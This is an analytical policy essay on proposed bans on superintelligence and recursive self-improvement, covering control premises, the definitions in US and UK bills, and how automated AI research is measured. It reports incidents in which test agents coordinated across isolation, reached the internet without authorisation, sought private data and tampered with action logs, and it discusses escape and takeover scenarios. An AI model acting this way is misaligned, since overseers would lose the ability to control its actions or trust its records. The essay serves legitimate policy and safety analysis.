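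Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject each recipient.

Automation also weakens human checking, because researchers who no longer do the work have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong and in time lose the expertise to fix it. A misaligned system could then pass its faults to the models it helps build, or deliberately corrupt them. Gordon Goldstein, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), quotes Anthropic's warning that today's rare faults could compound across generations, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

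One reply is that AI can do the checking too. This reply is most convincing in computer security, where attack and defence both happen in software and could speed up together. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could speed up safety research. They also accept that AI systems might far surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they do so generally, which would give society more time.

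A simpler objection is that AI capabilities will grow faster than a company can test them only if the company allows it. The company decides when to start each training run in the loop, so it can stop after any of them and test the result for as long as it likes.

That is true, but the company has to want to stop, which competition makes harder, and it has to know when to stop. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has a precise way to tell when an intelligence explosion has begun. Outsiders would have even less warning, because companies first use their best research systems internally, where customers and regulators don't see them. The premise therefore holds unless somebody is watching and can stop the work. It is a good argument for inspections and the power to halt a company's work, but a weaker one for banning that work.

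### Whether anyone can control a far more capable system

The third premise concerns assurance, and it could be true even if control usually worked. Engineers cannot read a model's aims from its weights or write in new ones, so they have to train the model, test it and watch what it does. Scher and colleagues judge these methods by how they perform on much easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers try to block, and the models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to stop them. Scher and colleagues argue that success is far from guaranteed and that developers are not on course to achieve it in time, though they do not claim to prove that control will fail.

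AI systems become harder to oversee as they improve. Chan and colleagues report that this has happened with recent generations, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. They also describe reliably using AI systems to oversee other AI systems as an unsolved problem.

The incidents of summer 2026 are the most direct evidence. Before the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 agents, isolated from one another, to cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated anyway, gained access to the internet without permission, sought private information on the platform, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute have since published reports on other incidents during cyber testing.

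These agents were far from superintelligent, and OpenAI had chosen their task and built the environment meant to contain them. If control can fail under those conditions, a company has little reason to expect it to hold over a system that understands that environment better than the engineers do. The attempt to alter the records is especially worrying because overseers of any system depend on some record of what it did.

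Still, the agents were working on security tests, which involve finding ways into computer systems, and a better enclosure might have contained them. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research later studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so the tampering did not hide everything. The incidents show that a leading company could not guarantee that its agents would stay within their authority, but they are much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would try to do.

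The most hopeful objection is that AI might solve the control problem itself. Chan and colleagues cite an April 2026 experiment in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions than human experts to the problem of how a weaker overseer can train a stronger model. Anyone controlling a superintelligence would have to do something close to this. If millions of AI systems could work on such problems, safety research might keep up with AI capabilities.

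However, researchers could score the result of that experiment, and AI systems do best where that is possible. It is much harder to score in advance whether a new system will behave well once it has real power. The people in charge would also have to trust the AI researchers' conclusions, and if they already had a sound way to judge whether to trust them, much of the problem would be solved. So AI help may well bring a method of control closer, but it isn't yet a method itself. This premise has the most evidence behind it of the five.

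### Whether a loss of control would be permanent

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive and learn from many of the dangers of AI, including economic upheaval, war, engineered diseases and police states. They treat a system that could permanently take power from humanity as a different kind of risk. Such a system might kill people to stop them from building a rival AI, or because it was pursuing goals that didn't include human survival.

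Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction.

Some people who used to be less worried now share this concern. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He said this while announcing that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit arm, so he evidently thinks that work inside OpenAI can still reduce the risk.

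Control might become impossible to regain if AI systems kept running outside their operators' computers and formed lasting networks that are hard to contain, as Chan and colleagues describe. But even a very capable system would at first need electricity, chips and people to maintain both. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments and building supply chains for specialised materials take time. While an escaped system still depended on people, they might be able to cut it off, perhaps at great cost.

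Defenders of the premise can answer that a superintelligence would also be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it could behave well until it no longer needed them. But this answer comes from the definition of superintelligence, and nobody can test it. It is plausible for a system that outperforms everyone at everything, but permanent loss of control is much less likely with the agents of 2026 or with successors that are only moderately better.

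Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. They call that risk unacceptable, so their case does not depend on extinction being certain. Societies already take strict precautions against accidents, such as those in the nuclear industry, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

The 10% is an opinion rather than a measurement. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction if somebody builds AI that can outperform humans at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and a chief executive who sells AI has no obvious reason to exaggerate it. But the argument doesn't depend much on the exact number, because even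 a 1% chance of extinction would be many times greater than the risks Scher and colleagues compare it with.

The argument depends much more on what the ban would achieve. A ban cannot reduce the risk to zero, because somebody may break it, and it would delay medical cures and other benefits that faster progress might bring years or decades sooner. The 10% figure is a reason to look for a large reduction in the risk, but it doesn't show whether a ban would bring one.

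### Whether control can come first

Every conditional ban depends on researchers being able to meet its condition while it is in force. But researchers often can't discover what can go wrong with a capable system until they have one to study. For example, they could not have observed a thousand agents coordinating across a boundary meant to separate them until a company had agents able to do it.

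Ord's own worry about large jumps supports this objection. If people learn to handle AI by living with moderately powerful systems, as he suggests, they have to build those systems first.

The treaty's drafters can reply that researchers already have plenty to study. Current models lie, cheat and fall for tricks, and nobody knows how to prevent this reliably. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so safety work on those systems could go on for years. On this view, a laboratory that cannot make today's models honest does not need a more powerful one to find out whether it is ready.

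The reply works for the problems that today's models have. But Scher and colleagues also expect far harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced capability levels, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers can never safely observe the problems that matter most, which is a serious difficulty for a conditional ban. Work on weaker systems would then not show directly that a control method will work on stronger ones. Researchers would need a theory that reliably predicts the behavior of much stronger systems, and no such theory exists. Scher and colleagues allow for decades of work, but they give no reason to expect it to succeed.

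A ban could also slow the research needed to assure control. Automated safety research is AI research done by AI, so a broad prohibition on recursive self-improvement might forbid the experiment in which AI systems beat human experts on a safety problem. Drafters could exempt safety work, but a better way to train a model to follow instructions can also make it a better research assistant, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their projects as safety work.

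This is the weakest of the five premises. Nothing shows it to be false, but most of the support for it is hope.

### Which premises each ban needs

The case for banning superintelligence depends on premises 3 and 4, that nobody can now assure control of such a system and that a failure would be permanent. If people could switch off a misbehaving superintelligence and try again, ordinary safety regulation might be enough. The case does not depend on the feedback loop, because scaling alone might produce superintelligence even if self-improvement always stalled.

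A ban on recursive self-improvement alone depends mainly on premises 1 and 2. If automated research never accelerates much, it is largely another way to make engineers more productive. It would still carry one danger, because a misaligned system that helps build its successors could corrupt them even if the process took years.

The case for such a ban depends on weaker claims about control. Supporters need only show that companies cannot reliably supervise the AI systems now doing their research. The incidents of 2026 are much better evidence for that than for predictions about how a superintelligence would behave. Supporters also don't need to show that every loss of control would be permanent. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is most likely to come first in narrow fields where computers can check the results, such as programming. A system that became far better than people at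 breaking into computers could do enormous damage without being superintelligent, and the damage might be repairable.

Both kinds of ban can be temporary only if premise 5 is true. Yudkowsky might accept a permanent ban, since he thinks the alternative is extinction. Bengio hopes that people can eventually build superintelligence safely, so a permanent ban would be a different proposal from the one he signed.

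## Defining superintelligence in law

The leading bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligence permanently. As recently as March 2026, a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) for a moratorium on new AI data centres used the language of a conditional ban, quoting the Statement on Superintelligence, including the words "not lifted before". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September, would make the prohibition permanent. The British bill, drafted by the non-profit ControlAI, also has no expiry date or condition for lifting the ban, which would last until a later Parliament repealed it.

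People can sign an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence without agreeing on exactly what it is. A criminal law has to be more precise, because engineers who could go to prison for building something need to know beforehand what is illegal. Some drafters define superintelligence by comparing AI systems with people, while others define it by what a system could do to a government.

### Systems that outperform people

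The Statement on Superintelligence sets the highest threshold, since its preamble describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The American bill sets a lower threshold, and its sponsors changed the wording in September.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, covered any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more loosely described systems that "surpass human intelligence" and added systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The release that accompanied the bill on 23 September, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's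 *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports the bill text in nearly the same terms, as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The bill's definition therefore requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains, whereas the summary also covered systems that match it across a broad range.

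The change from "match" to "exceed" matters because the earlier wording would have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well as superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that merely equals people at most kinds of thinking, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) treats superintelligence as the stage after it. "Most domains" is probably also harder to meet than "a broad range", though still far easier than the Statement's "essentially all".

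The final wording does not specify which humans a system must outperform. Suppose a model drafts contracts better than most lawyers but worse than a few specialists. It exceeds "human cognitive performance" in that domain if the comparison is with a typical lawyer, but not if it is with the best one. The Statement avoids this problem by requiring a system to outperform everyone.

It is also unclear how to count domains. Suppose a regulator tests ten, and a model beats people in six of them, including mathematics, programming and law. The model is prohibited, because six is most of ten. If the regulator then splits "dealing with people" into negotiating, teaching, managing and counselling, there are thirteen domains. The same model still beats people in only six, which is now less than half, so it becomes legal.

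American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. Caleb Max, who heads a national AI association that favours business-friendly laws, told reporters that the bill's penalties were badly defined and probably unconstitutional, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. A regulator could remove much of the vagueness by publishing a list of domains, a test for each and the group of people to compare systems against, but developers could then use the tests to keep their systems just below the threshold.

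### Systems that could overpower a government

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention human intelligence. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the bill to Parliament on 8 September 2026, and his text may differ in detail from ControlAI's draft.

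Sanders and Casar use a similar test as the second half of their definition, so a system that does not meet the first half, the comparison with humans, can still be illegal. Stan describes the second half as covering a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' release gives overthrowing the federal government as an example. TRT Haber reports that ControlAI praised this part of the American bill because legislators would not have to work out in advance how a superintelligence would operate. ControlAI uses this method itself, but its argument is a good one, because an outcome definition would still apply to a system that could seize power in a way nobody had foreseen.

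Proving that a system meets the definition is difficult. An examiner can give a model the same mathematics exam as a hundred professors, but cannot let it try to overthrow the government. The evidence would have to come from smaller tests, such as attacks on simulated networks, and experts could disagree for years about what the results imply.

Whether a model meets an outcome definition also depends on how well the authorities defend themselves. Suppose a model can disable the computers of every British police force. It may stop counting as a superintelligence if the police repair the flaws it exploits, and count again if they later install worse software. Its developer could start or stop committing an offence without changing anything. A definition that compares models with humans is more stable, because human abilities change slowly.

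ControlAI's draft doesn't require the AI to act on its own, either. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that an earlier amendment by Sobel did, since it covered systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The newer definition could include a hacking tool that is dangerous only when a hostile state's officers use it, which few people would call superintelligent, though it might well deserve a ban.

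A third bill combines the two approaches. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It defines a superintelligence as a system that can pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, can match or exceed people in most domains, and might be able to change itself in ways that escape human control. The definition also covers systems that people could easily modify to have all three abilities. It matters less than the definitions in the other two bills because this bill requires developers to submit to testing but does not forbid superintelligence.

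### Four hard cases

The definitions give different answers for systems that already exist or that developers could plausibly build soon.

| System | Statement on Superintelligence | US bill, comparison with humans | US bill, power over humanity | UK draft | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats experts at mathematics, fails at much else | No | Depends on how regulators count domains | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
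| Superhuman at hacking and nothing else | No | No | Only in an extreme case | Quite possibly | No |
| Many ordinary agents working together | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if the group is powerful enough | Yes, if the group is powerful enough | Unclear |
| Harmless until somebody modifies it | Not yet | Not yet, on the final wording | Not yet | Not yet, but building it could be a crime | Yes, if the change is easy |

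The best models of 2026 beat experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming but still make mistakes that no competent adult would. The Statement's definition of superintelligence clearly excludes them. The American bill's definition might not, and Max said that some company executives could claim to have passed its threshold already, which would make the bill in effect a ban on AI. That seems exaggerated if "most domains" includes practical and social skills and the comparison is with competent professionals. But he could be right if regulators chose mainly subjects with written examinations.

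A narrow cyber system that could break into almost any computer, but could not hold a conversation, would fall outside every definition that compares AI with humans, because it beats them in only one domain. The British definition might catch it, since disabling the police or the intelligence services through their computers would render them ineffective. ControlAI's draft doesn't settle whether a system has to be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. The American outcome test is harder to meet, because few computer attacks could disempower humanity. The word "plan" also matters, because a tool that finds security holes on request might have the capability without being able to plan anything. The word appears in the 3 September summary and in press accounts of the bill, but the release of 23 September describes only "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity".

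The July attack on Hugging Face shows why legislators cannot assess models only one at a time. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. Sanders's office quotes one message as "We should obey collective". If "system" means each agent, none of them comes close to meeting any of the definitions. If it means the whole group, any comparison with humans requires deciding whether to compare a thousand agents with one person or with an organisation of a thousand people. The outcome tests avoid that question because they depend only on what the group can do. ControlAI's draft helps here by defining an AI system very broadly, as any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. It would still be hard to decide whom to prosecute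 if the agents belonged to several companies.

A developer might train a model with dangerous abilities and then train it to refuse to use them. The model would still have the abilities, and someone with access to its weights might remove the refusals with a little more training. The 3 September summary covered this case with the phrase "can easily be modified", and S. 2938 also covers it. The 23 September release and Stan's account of the definition don't include the phrase. If the bill itself omits it, a company could build a model that needs only an easy modification to become a superintelligence and argue that it had built nothing illegal.

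Keeping the phrase would create a different problem, because what counts as an easy modification changes over time. A company might publish a model's weights after careful checks, and a year later someone might find an inexpensive way to make the model far more capable. The published copies would then fit the definition, and the company could not recall them.

### Why the bills also restrict precursors

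Even with a perfect definition, a developer would learn too late whether a model met it. Engineers find out what a model can do by testing it after training, or at best partway through. A company trying to build a better programming assistant might discover afterwards that it had built something illegal. Punishing the company would not undo the creation of a dangerous system. A ban on superintelligence therefore needs rules about what comes before it, which the bills call *precursors*.

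ControlAI's draft regulates three kinds:

- **Resources** are measurable inputs to building a superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list computing power as one. The suppliers whom the minister designated, with priority for the largest, would record who used their chips, how much they used and for what purpose, and every supplier would have to report suspected offences.
- **Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close. The draft names four: breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction.
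- **Accelerants** are goals that would make superintelligence much more likely if somebody achieved them. The only one that the draft names is automated AI research, and working on it intentionally would be a crime in itself.

These rules would affect companies much sooner than the ban on superintelligence would. Activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of the four skills count as helping to develop a superintelligence, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. A company that deliberately trained a model to find and exploit security holes, so that its customers could repair them, could be committing this offence, and it could not use the benefits as a defence.

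Companies that improve these skills by accident could also be prosecuted. Developers would have to take precautions the minister prescribes, such as filtering training data and making sure training does not reward the four skills. If a model nevertheless got materially better at one of them, the court would presume there was a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had ignored the risk or gone ahead when a reasonable person would not have. But general-purpose models tend to get better at many things at once, and a model that understands software better will usually also be better at attacking it. The draft could therefore stop much ordinary work on frontier models in Britain, even if none of the models came close to overpowering the government.

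Sanders and Casar also use a list of abilities, but accounts of its legal effect differ. Roll Call reports a ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including being able to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes the ability of systems to modify their own functions as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because current models already lie to users, so a strict ban on AI that can deceive people would immediately outlaw the leading models. According to the sponsors' summaries, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would make little sense if every system with such a capability were illegal.

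The list also includes the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, according to TRT Haber. An adviser who worked on the bill said the aim was to prevent recursive self-improvement, and Casar said the same on a press call, Common Dreams reported. The bill would thus restrict a process as well as the level of capability it is named after.

Until its rules are ready, the American bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, only about twice the figure Scher and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120B. The treaty they propose would also limit the scale of training, so that inspectors could count operations without having to recognise a superintelligence. A fixed number is much easier to apply than a phrase like "most domains", but it would allow more capable models each year as training methods improve.

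### Powers and penalties

The American pause would begin as soon as the bill became law and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Unlike the ban, the pause has a condition for lifting it, but that condition concerns the government's readiness and requires no proof that AI is safe. A president could shorten the pause by appointing people to write weak rules quickly, or prolong it for years by leaving posts empty.

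After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would submit a plan before development and get approval before releasing the result to the public. An advisory board of scientists would help the department write the rules. If somebody built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the business.

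The British draft relies on the Home Secretary instead of a new department, and its penalties are harsher for individuals. Anyone who develops, deploys or operates a superintelligence, or automates AI research, could be imprisoned for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to confiscate the model's weights, training data and hardware and normally order their destruction. The text still needs work, because the penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions mistakenly refers to a subsection about the minister's duty to review them.

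Some of the draft's most useful powers don't depend on defining superintelligence. If one of the four skills in a system approached a level that endangered national security, the Home Secretary could order its developer to stop for up to six months, even if the developer had obeyed every rule. The Home Secretary could renew the order after giving Parliament reasons. Inspectors could enter company premises and test a system without letting the company watch, which would make it harder for developers to prepare a model for the test. The Home Secretary would also have to create a scheme to encourage companies to report accidents by protecting those that had taken the required precautions.

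Under ControlAI's proposal, an offence requires a substantial part of the work to take place in the United Kingdom. A company that designed a model in London and trained it in Texas might be covered, but one that did everything in Texas would not. The proposal therefore includes a duty to seek a worldwide ban, with at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year. The American bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements and makes export controls part of the policy. Neither government can guarantee that other countries will agree, so each would have to enforce its ban at home in the meantime.

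S. 2938 is much milder. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced systems, and nobody could deploy one commercially without complying. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to the text at congress.wiki. At that minimum rate, a year of violations would come to $365 million, which the largest developers could afford. The prohibition applies only to deployment, so a company might be able to build a superintelligence and use it internally as long as it gave the government any information requested.

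### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills had become law by early October 2026, and none looked likely to soon. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government said it would not support Sobel's bill on the day he presented it, though it was considering narrower measures against national security risks. According to Westminster Brief, a minister in the House of Lords had answered doubts about the existing rules in January by pointing to current regulators and the AI Security Institute.

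The bill's second reading, its first debate on the general principle, is set for 13 November. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Sobel argues that the bill will still force ministers to confront the danger. He is one of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, and he wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 chairmanship to advance the issue.

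In the United States, the Sanders-Casar bill "faces long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but some people who share its sponsors' worries have not. One of them, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, wants a "more measured approach". Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school praised the urgency but thought the bill neglected other methods, such as independent bodies that check companies' safety practices.

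Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has support from both parties, but it had not advanced since going to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

Sanders and Casar want their bill to be a priority if Democrats win both houses in the midterm elections on 3 November. They would have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. They would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He seems to have meant AI in general, since he has ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents.

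## Defining recursive self-improvement so that it can be forbidden

Recursive self-improvement is harder to forbid than superintelligence because AI already does much of the work of building AI. Drafters have to decide when using an ordinary tool becomes an offence.

### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic publishes the most figures. Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the company's new code in May 2026, up from "low single-digits" before the launch of its coding agent in February 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* The figure counts code merged into the company's shared software and doesn't show who decided what that code was for.

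Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, warns that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a lot to assume, since a model may write fifty lines where a person would have written twenty. Others at METR disagree with him.

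Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is closer to what a law would need. On this index, the share of work that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached a milestone it calls an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

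In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues provided a small outside check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that AI can do the engineering long before it can be trusted with the scientific judgement.

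METR has examined this most closely, spending 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

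In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that no AI system disclosed by a company sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They add that companies don't systematically report how much research they have automated or how many improvements began as an AI's idea.

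### Four cases for testing a definition

Any proposed definition has to deal with at least these cases:

1. **Code completion.** An engineer types the start of a function, a model suggests the rest, and the engineer accepts or rejects it.
2. **Overnight tuning.** An engineer asks an agent to make a training script run faster and goes home. The agent tries two hundred versions, measures each, and presents the best in the morning.
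3. **AI-written training data.** A current model writes and marks millions of practice problems, which the company uses to train the next model.
4. **A successor nobody follows.** AI systems design a new model and plan its training. A manager who cannot follow the design approves it.

Few people want to ban code completion, which programmers in every industry use. The fourth case is close to what campaigners fear, since people keep only nominal control. Reasonable people could disagree on the middle two. Overnight tuning is already very effective. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* reports that Claude's speed-ups on tasks such as rewriting training code to run faster rose from threefold in mid-2025 to 52-fold.

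### Drawing the line at human involvement

The most natural definition forbids AI from improving AI without people. Anthropic's strict definition, which requires full autonomy, is of this kind.

An OpenAI employee makes a similar distinction in *Iron Makes Iron*, a post in the personal newsletter Hyperdimensional. In "weak recursion", a technology is an important input to making better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron tools to make more iron. In "strong recursion", the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. *Iron Makes Iron* argues that weak recursion is normal in the history of technology and shouldn't be banned, but supports laws that keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". It finds almost no evidence of strong recursion at Anthropic. METR measured progress on "well-specified tasks", and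 the author suspects that people usually specified them.

Human involvement can mean directing the work or approving it. The difference matters for the overnight agent because the engineer set the goal in the evening and will judge the result in the morning, but took no part in the two hundred experiments in between. If the law required approval of every change, the engineer would have to stay up all night, and the agent would be of little use. A law that required approval only at the start and end would let a company run an agent alone for six months.

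Drafters could require people to set the goal and decide how to measure success. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, explains why this would help by comparing recursive self-improvement to asking an AI for a better child, then asking that child for a better child of its own. Each generation may also be asked to refine what "better" means, and after a few generations the result could be quite different from anything people originally wanted. A rule that reserved the definition of "better" for people would still allow overnight tuning.

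It would also allow the fourth case, because the manager could set the goal as "make the next model better at research", choose a standard benchmark, and approve a design they didn't understand.

### Drawing the line at the share of work

A legislature could instead cap the share of AI research that AI may do, for example at half. The cap would be a single number, and regulators could watch a company approach it.

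But the result depends on what they count. AI's share of the work at Anthropic was above 80% in May when measured by lines of code, but 26% three months later when measured by the tasks Claude leads. The share of tasks can also change without people doing any less. Suppose a company completes 1,000 research tasks a month and AI leads 260 of them. Because AI is cheap, the company then adds 1,000 small experiments that it would otherwise have skipped, all led by AI. AI's share rises from 26% to 63%, although people still lead the same 740 tasks. A company that wanted a lower figure could split its employees' work into more tasks.

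Tasks also differ greatly in importance. Choosing which kind of model to build next might take a few people one week, a tiny share of the company's work. But the company would lose more control if AI made that choice than if AI wrote all of its code.

A cap of 100% would avoid outlawing ordinary work but would apply too late, if it applied at all. Hindustan Times gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, a task AI may not be able to do for some time. A company whose employees still handled such deals would never reach full automation, even if AI designed and trained every model. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

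### Drawing the line at a doubling of progress

A third definition is based on the speed of progress, regardless of how companies divide the work. In law, recursive self-improvement would begin once AI had at least doubled the pace of AI progress for a sustained period. This addresses the concern that AI will improve too quickly for people to check it, whether or not the self-improvement loop can sustain itself.

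To apply the rule, a regulator would need a measure of progress, a baseline period, and a way to estimate how much of the change AI caused. METR's assessment shows how hard this is, even with access to a company's internal data. Anthropic's scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

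Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, which would make the later growth look more dramatic. The index may also exaggerate real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to mark.

The regulator then has to separate AI's contribution from everything else. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 of the old pace, and AI accounts for 0.72 of it. By this simple reckoning, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Total progress would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace before AI's contribution amounted to a doubling. A company could therefore exceed a limit worded as "progress has doubled" while staying under one worded as "AI has doubled progress".

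METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But *Hyperdimensional* argues that companies have also bought enormous amounts of compute for inference, which runs the agents that write code and analyse experiments. Much of the speed-up credited to AI might therefore come from spending more on running it. This may not matter for a ban, since a company that pays to run a million AI researchers has still used AI to accelerate its research. But it does affect whether the acceleration will continue once the budget stops growing.

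The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows what might happen in court. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it will adopt as its models improve, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In August, the company stated in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate of just under two and calling it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

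In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but think those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. They also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic warned investors in an amended filing for its stock market flotation that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already met it, as the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

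These people had unusually good information and mostly wanted to get the answer right, yet they could not agree whether the company was above or below the line. A jury could hardly convict an engineer on such evidence. The public has even less to go on, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that the company would soon report where it stands against its own policy.

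A speed limit would also work slowly, because it takes months of results to show that the pace of progress has doubled, and by then the models responsible are already in use. A company that broke the limit wouldn't know which activity to stop, since everything from code completion to AI-written data contributes to the pace. But even with a wide margin of error, the measure could help inspectors decide when to investigate.

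### The companies' own thresholds

Several companies already use thresholds for automated research to decide when they need stronger safeguards. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose safety policies cover the risk from such research.

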